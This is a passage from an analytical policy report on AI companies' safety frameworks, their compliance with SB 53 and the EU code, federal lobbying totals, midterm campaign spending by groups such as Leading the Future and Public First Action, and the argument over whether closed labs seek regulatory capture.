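Meta's example standard for biology is less reassuring. It would require a model above the moderate level to respond safely to at least 80% of hazardous test questions, or at least 40% when someone uses typical tricks to get around the refusals. At 40%, an attacker who tried three separate questions would have a 94% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer, if the results were independent. Not every unsafe answer would be correct or useful, and Meta says it may raise the standard. A closed service could also suspend the account after the first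 attempt.

For published weights, Meta says it also considers attackers who retrain the model. The model's refusals would do almost nothing to stop them, as OpenAI found with gpt-oss. Applied strictly, Meta's framework allows it to publish weights only if the model would still pose moderate risk or less after such retraining. OpenAI used nearly the same test when it released gpt-oss, so the two companies' practices are more alike than they appear in the table.

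The companies differ mainly in what they can do after release. OpenAI's framework relies heavily on monitoring users, which Meta can't do with downloaded copies of its models. Meta does commit to updating its published report after a major incident or when a closed model becomes open. Both companies also make the final judgement internally. At Meta, the decision belongs to the Chief AI Officer, who runs the programme that builds the models, or to a director who reports to that officer.

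Meta's revision also partly fixes the baseline problem in its earlier policy, which asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. The main test is now whether the model would "substantially contribute" to one, and Meta decides which dangers to cover by asking what people could do without general-purpose AI. But under its definition of an uplift study, the comparison group still has access to "existing AI models", so a rival's open-weight model would make Meta's own look less dangerous.

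Meta softened the consequences when it adopted the stricter test. At the high level, "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations", and at the critical level, "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations". Meta made these changes before Muse Spark launched. Under SB 53, large developers write their own rules, so they can loosen them if they publish the new version and explain the change.

### Whether opponents complied differently

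The companies' earlier positions did not reliably predict what they did. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and had its framework ready before the deadline, which is consistent with supporters complying more readily. OpenAI signed the whole EU code and now says it supports SB 53, but it faces the most serious allegations under that law. Meta opposed SB 1047 and refused to sign the EU code, but it published a loss-of-control assessment for Muse Spark, the kind of assessment that OpenAI allegedly omitted for Astra. Mistral asked for a delay and then signed the code.

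There are too few companies to draw a firm conclusion about whether their opinions of a law affect their conduct. Suppose two of four developers opposed a law and two of the four later published their frameworks late. Even if opinion had no effect on conduct, there would be a one-in-six chance that the two late companies were the two opponents. The real sample is no larger, and most companies can't easily be sorted into supporters and opponents. Meta, for example, opposed one California bill and called the next a positive step.

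Scrutiny is uneven as well. The Midas Project examined OpenAI's releases closely, and the Hugging Face break-in gave regulators an obvious reason to do the same. Meta and Google may face no similar allegation only because nobody has looked as hard at them. It is also easier to show that a company broke a specific promise than a vague one, so counting alleged breaches can make a more informative framework look worse. The comparison should become fairer from 2028, when Illinois will require every large developer to hire an outside auditor.

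## Lobbying and campaign money, and the charge of regulatory capture

Meta spends more on federal lobbying than any other company in this dispute, but Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their spending fastest. Companies and investors have also put much larger sums into the 2026 midterm elections. Critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of wanting safety rules that would hold back cheaper competitors. Companies and investors that gain from open-weight models also have reasons to influence the rules, and some have committed more money.

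### Federal lobbying totals

Companies that lobby the US federal government must report their spending every quarter. The table gives totals in millions of dollars. Most come from two reviews of these filings by Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics: *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories During First Year* and *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). The 2024 figures marked "about" are calculated from the percentage changes that Issue One reports.

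Tech Oversight Project lists most of the figures for early 2026, and Legilist, a database of filings, lists Anthropic's for 2024 and 2025. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) gives Meta's figure for the latest quarter. The figures for Andreessen Horowitz come from The American Bazaar, Axios (2025) and Revolving Door Project, in order of year.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Months covered in 2026 |
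|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | about 24 | 26.3 | 19.0 | January to September |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | about 15 | 16.6 | 9.4 | January to June |
| Microsoft | about 10 | 10.1 | 5.6 | January to June |
| Nvidia | 0.6 | 5.0 | 2.6 | January to June |
| OpenAI | about 1.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 | January to June |
| Anthropic | 0.25 (October to December only) | 3.1 | 3.5 | January to June |
| Andreessen Horowitz | 1.8 | 1.4 (January to June only) | 0.7 | January to March |

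Nvidia's lobbying spending grew almost eightfold in 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI both set company records in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). By the end of June, Anthropic had spent more than in all of 2025.

Lobbying spending kept growing over the summer. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from a watchdog that investigates the federal government, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million from July to September, 61% more than a year earlier. POGO's percentages imply that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but the Issue One figures in the table add up to only $4.4 million.

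Other counts of lobbying spending also disagree, so the trends are more reliable than the exact totals. Anthropic's own filing for the last quarter of 2025 reports $840,000, but the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* reports $1.1 million. Double counting may explain part of the difference, because a company's filing should already include what it pays outside lobbying firms, and adding those firms' own filings counts some money twice. For Alphabet, *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports $13.1 million in 2025, $3.5 million less than Issue One does.

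### What the forms leave out

OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2025) follows the standard form, in which a company names its lobbyists and the government jobs they used to hold, lists the issues and bills they worked on and the parts of government they contacted, and gives one total for the quarter's lobbying spending. The company does not have to disclose its position on those issues or bills.

Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that from April to June Anthropic's lobbyists worked on issues including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, and met officials at the White House and the Commerce Department. Anthropic wants tighter export controls on chips, but in June it was also objecting to the export-control order against Claude Fable 5. "Export controls" could refer to either, so the term alone doesn't show whether Anthropic was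 lobbying for more controls or fewer.

The form also doesn't divide the total among bills. A company that spends $1 million and lists ten bills may have spent nearly all of it on one. Meta's total is especially hard to interpret because the largest technology companies also lobby on content moderation, privacy, digital taxes and online safety (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025). In 2026, according to Issue One, Meta tried to get legal immunity for the industry added to a bill on children's safety online. Andreessen Horowitz also lobbies on cryptocurrency. Most of Anthropic's lobbying, by contrast, probably concerns AI in some way, so its $3.1 million in 2025 may have bought more work on frontier rules than the table suggests.

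The federal totals omit most lobbying of state governments, although companies have won and lost their clearest fights over frontier rules in the states. Trade associations file separately from their member companies. TechNet, which opposed California's SB 53 while Anthropic was a member, spent $440,000 in the second quarter of 2026.

Companies also reach officials in ways that the lobbying totals don't include. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, lists gifts to Trump's 2025 inauguration of $1 million each from Google, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia, and $750,000 from Microsoft. Issue One reports that Mark Zuckerberg has joined a White House advisory council on AI, and that Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang are also advising the administration.

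### Leading the Future, Meta's groups and Public First Action

In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and other investors announced Leading the Future, a $100 million political network that opposes what it considers unnecessary AI regulation. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz Backs $100 Million Pro-AI Political Push* (2025) names OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna and the search start-up Perplexity among the other early backers. The network includes super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, and non-profits, which generally don't have to name their donors.

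Leading the Future and its affiliates raised $50.8 million in 2025. Marc Andreessen and his co-founder Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reports that by mid-April the two had given another $25 million and the super PAC had more than $51 million left to spend.

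Andreessen Horowitz has given even more in total, with more than $115.5 million in political donations for the midterm elections, according to a New York Times analysis cited in Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor*. The firm's interest in cryptocurrency probably accounts for some of that.

Meta has its own political operation, focused on the states. It pledged tens of millions of dollars to each of two groups, one for California and the other for state candidates across the country. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, also citing The New York Times, puts Meta's 2026 budget for electing state officials friendly to AI at $65 million. That is more than twice what Meta spent on federal lobbying in 2025, which makes sense for a company worried about state laws.

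Anthropic has funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First, which backs candidates who favour safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Earle's *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (2026) reports that a second $20 million followed in late July. Anthropic's employees can also give up to $5,000 each a year to a smaller committee, AnthroPAC, which donates to candidates of both parties (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates*, 2026).

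Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". That is an exaggeration, since Anthropic had given $40 million by September, but opponents of strict rules do have more money. Leading the Future planned to spend $125 million in 2026. Adding Meta's budget brings the total to $190 million, nearly five times Anthropic's contribution. These figures combine planned spending with actual donations, and they exclude the final weeks before the November vote and Public First's other donors.

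Public First Action, the group's campaign arm, had spent little of its money by September. Earle found that it had spent about $100,000 on an advertisement supporting Nikki Budzinski, an Illinois Democrat who favours government oversight of AI. The largest effort reported by then was for Alex Bores.

### The Bores contest and win rates

Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the state Assembly, ran for Congress in 2026. Leading the Future campaigned against him, while Public First Action gave $3 million to a group supporting him. Earle describes the donation as part of a $10 million effort by groups affiliated with Anthropic. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another Democratic member of the Assembly.

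Leading the Future can claim a success against Bores, the best-known sponsor of a frontier AI law. But it's impossible to tell from a single race whether its attacks decided the outcome, since voters could also weigh the two candidates' many other positions, and Bores had millions of dollars of outside support. The result couldn't undo the RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul had already signed.

Political groups often advertise the share of their candidates who won, but this is a poor measure of influence because a group can back people who are likely to win anyway. Suppose one group supports 40 candidates in safe seats and ten in even races, and its money has no effect. About 45 of the 50 will win, or 90%. Another group supports only ten candidates, all in even races, and raises each one's chance of winning from 50% to 60%. About six of them will win, so the second group has a lower win rate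 even though only its money had an effect.

A campaign could also influence politicians it does not target. Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the large technology companies, quotes a warning that the industry wants to "discipline candidates who might restrain their power". A legislator who saw what happened to Bores might quietly drop a bill, and that effect would not show up in a win rate. So far, however, state legislators have not seemed very intimidated. The Illinois House voted unanimously for outside audits in May, a month after Leading the Future disclosed its $51 million, and the Massachusetts Senate voted for stricter evaluations in July.

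### Measuring influence

*Generative Influence*, by the consumer group Public Citizen, is the broadest count of AI lobbyists. Public Citizen searched House disclosure data for mentions of artificial intelligence and found that more than 3,500 people lobbied on the subject in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists and 168% more than three years earlier. The count includes anyone who reported lobbying on AI even once, however little time they spent on it and whether they worked on frontier models or on other topics, such as AI in hospitals. It also covers lobbyists on every side.

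Some of those people work against AI companies. In 2025 the music industry's main trade association paid lobbyists more than $1 million, and a songwriters' group paid lobbyists more than Anthropic did, according to Bloomberg Government. Both groups wanted to protect copyright. A rise in AI lobbying can therefore come from opponents of AI companies as well as from the companies themselves.

It is much harder to show that spending changed a decision. Issue One says the companies' spending "paid off" and cites Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws as one of the industry's biggest wins. But an administration that already disliked regulation might have issued the order anyway. The order also did less than Issue One's term "moratorium" implies, since California's SB 53 took effect the next month and Illinois has since passed a stricter law.

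Spending is not a good guide to access. Axios observed in July 2025 that Nvidia was winning major victories in Washington while spending less than other technology giants. *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (Birnbaum and Seddiq, 2026) describes the venture capital firm as a key adviser to White House officials and Republican congressional aides, although its lobbying budget is less than a tenth of Meta's. Revolving Door Project notes that Scott Kupor, a former managing partner of the firm, runs the federal personnel office. That office doesn't write AI rules, so his appointment is weaker evidence of access than the firm's advisory role.

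Anthropic's best-documented influence on a bill, the August 2024 changes to California's SB 1047, also cost it little. The company sought the changes in a detailed letter, sent when it had only recently begun to lobby in Washington.

### How closed developers could gain from safety rules

Regulatory capture happens when rules serve the firms they regulate rather than the public. David Sacks and other critics say that Anthropic and OpenAI cite safety to argue for rules that would make it harder for open-weight competitors to release models.

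Testing and paperwork can have this effect because smaller companies don't pay proportionally less for them. Suppose a set of rules costs every frontier developer $5 million a year. That is less than 0.01% of the $65 billion in annual revenue that Anthropic was on course to earn as of August, but 10% of the revenue of a developer with $50 million. A rule can also require something only a closed developer can do, such as suspending a user or withdrawing a model. If open-weight developers then fall behind, customers have fewer cheap alternatives and closed developers can charge more.

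Axios noted in July that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, which makes the threat to their profit margins more urgent. Stokel-Walker (2026) similarly points out in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the big American labs are warning of risks just as cheaper Chinese models erode their advantage. James Andrew Lewis, a researcher and former US diplomat quoted by Earle, said, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors".

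But Axios also suggested that restricting open models could raise the cost of AI and slow its adoption, which might hurt the closed labs too.

Anthropic's arguments give the critics some support. When the government acted against Fable 5 in June, the company objected that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already made the same capability widely available, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*. Open-weight developers make the same marginal-risk argument. Anthropic used it when a restriction applied to its own product, but has been much less receptive when others use it to defend publishing weights. The Next Web reasonably answers that Anthropic wanted to keep selling a model it controlled and could still change or withdraw. The two positions are therefore consistent, but both also suit Anthropic's business.

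Anthropic's proposals on distillation fit the charge of regulatory capture better than its support for testing does. A crackdown on distillation would protect the company's investment and slow Moonshot, which Anthropic accuses of copying Claude on a large scale. Few other companies in the dispute can claim such direct commercial harm. If the accusation is true, though, Anthropic would have a reason to complain even if it did not want to suppress open models.

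The laws themselves support the charge less well. The heaviest duties in the three states fall on high-revenue developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, while Kimi K3 is probably below the compute threshold. The laws therefore do very little to burden open-weight competitors, even if Anthropic and OpenAI wanted them to. Anthropic's leaked federal draft supports the charge better because its lower threshold would probably cover Kimi K3, but the heaviest duties would still depend on revenue.

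Regulatory capture can also take the form of weak rules, which critics would miss if they looked only for barriers to competitors. The self-certified evaluators in Anthropic's draft and the liability shield that OpenAI supported in Illinois would place little burden on an open-weight competitor, but each could make regulation easier on the company that backed it.

### The same test for chip makers, cloud companies and investors

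Nvidia gains from the spread of open models and would lose sales if the United States tightened chip exports to China, as Amodei wants. Its warnings about restrictions therefore deserve the same suspicion as Anthropic's warnings about open weights. Microsoft and Amazon, as cloud providers, gain when customers face few limits on which models they can use.

Andreessen Horowitz has an interest in cheap models for the start-ups it funds and in fewer rules for those that build their own models. It can gain simply by preventing laws, without needing one that burdens a competitor. If that leaves the public exposed to a serious danger, the firm benefits while making the public worse off, just as a company does when it secures a rule that blocks competition. The firm and its founders have also put far more money into elections than Anthropic has.

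Several of Anthropic's critics have investments of their own to protect. According to Issue One, Sacks has sold some well-known holdings, but filings show that Sacks and Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm, still control more than 400 investments in AI-related companies. Bill Gurley, who said that open weights compete with Anthropic's "corporate economic strategy", is a partner at the venture capital firm Benchmark. Kai-Fu Lee, who found the companies missing from the July letter more interesting than the signatories, founded the Chinese open-model developer 01.AI. These critics may still be right about Anthropic, but anyone who dismisses Amodei's safety argument because of Anthropic's revenue should be equally ready to dismiss the critics' arguments because of their investments.

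A company's stake in the rules is a reason to check its claims, but not enough to reject them. Hugging Face's experience after its break-in gives some support to Nvidia's claim about defenders, and Anthropic is right that nobody can recall published weights.

### Replies to the charge

Supporters of the rules point out that Amodei's testing proposal and the state laws exempt small developers, which addresses the complaint that the rules would crush start-ups. The exemptions are less help to a well-funded open-weight developer at the frontier, which threatens Anthropic's prices far more than a small start-up does.

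Another reply is that the warnings came before the commercial threat. OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 dates from 2019 and Amodei's Senate warning from 2023, before open models were serious competition. The Next Web, which is critical of Anthropic, accepts that the company's position has not changed and says that the rest of the industry's has. A company inventing a safety concern years before it could profit from it would be strange. But the companies already planned to sell access to closed models, so they could have foreseen the competition. A company can also spend more on promoting a sincere belief once that belief becomes useful, and Anthropic's federal lobbying spending rose from $250,000 in the last quarter of 2024 to almost $2 million in the second quarter of 2026.

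Anthropic can also say that it has asked for rules that would cost it money. It supported annual audits in Illinois and more frequent evaluations in Massachusetts. A company of its size can easily afford an evaluator's fee, but evaluators in Massachusetts would publish their findings, and a bad report could embarrass a company that sells itself on safety. A company that only wanted to burden its competitors would probably have chosen rules that posed less risk to itself.

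### Business models and positions

| Company | Business interest | Open weights | Binding rules and campaign money | Fit with interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sells access to closed models | Opposed a ban; did not sign the July letter | Backed audits and evaluations; funded Public First Action | Partial |
| OpenAI | Sells access to closed models; has released some weights | Signed the letter late | Backed audits, opposed the Massachusetts evaluations; its president funds Leading the Future | Partial |
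| Google | Advertising, closed models and cloud | Signed the letter late | Opposed SB 1047 and the Massachusetts evaluations | Weak |
| Meta | Advertising; now sells its best models and releases others | Signed the letter | Opposed SB 1047; funds state campaigns | Good |
| Microsoft | Cloud and software; stake in OpenAI | Signed the letter | Signed the EU code | Interests conflict |
| Nvidia | Chips | Signed the letter | Accepted voluntary outside audits | Good on open weights |
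| Andreessen Horowitz | Investments in start-ups | Signed the letter | Opposed SB 1047; its founders fund Leading the Future | Good |

A company's business model predicts its view on open weights better than its view on binding rules. Nvidia, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz took the positions on open weights that their interests suggest. Google and OpenAI signed the letter even though cheaper open models compete with their main AI products, though they gave up little by signing.

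Anthropic and OpenAI are the most useful comparison on binding rules because they sell nearly the same thing to the same customers. They took opposite sides on the Illinois liability bill and the Massachusetts evaluations. In the midterms, Anthropic funded one campaign network and Brockman funded its main opponent. Brockman's donations were personal, so they don't prove what OpenAI wanted, but the companies' disagreements over bills were official. Something other than the business model must explain those disagreements, perhaps the beliefs of the people in charge or Anthropic's wish to be known for safety.

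OpenAI's interest in lighter regulation also doesn't easily explain its request for a stronger SB 53, although the company had a reputation to repair after the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei's rejection of a ban on Chinese open models is a clearer exception, since he acknowledged that a ban would have shielded Anthropic from competition.
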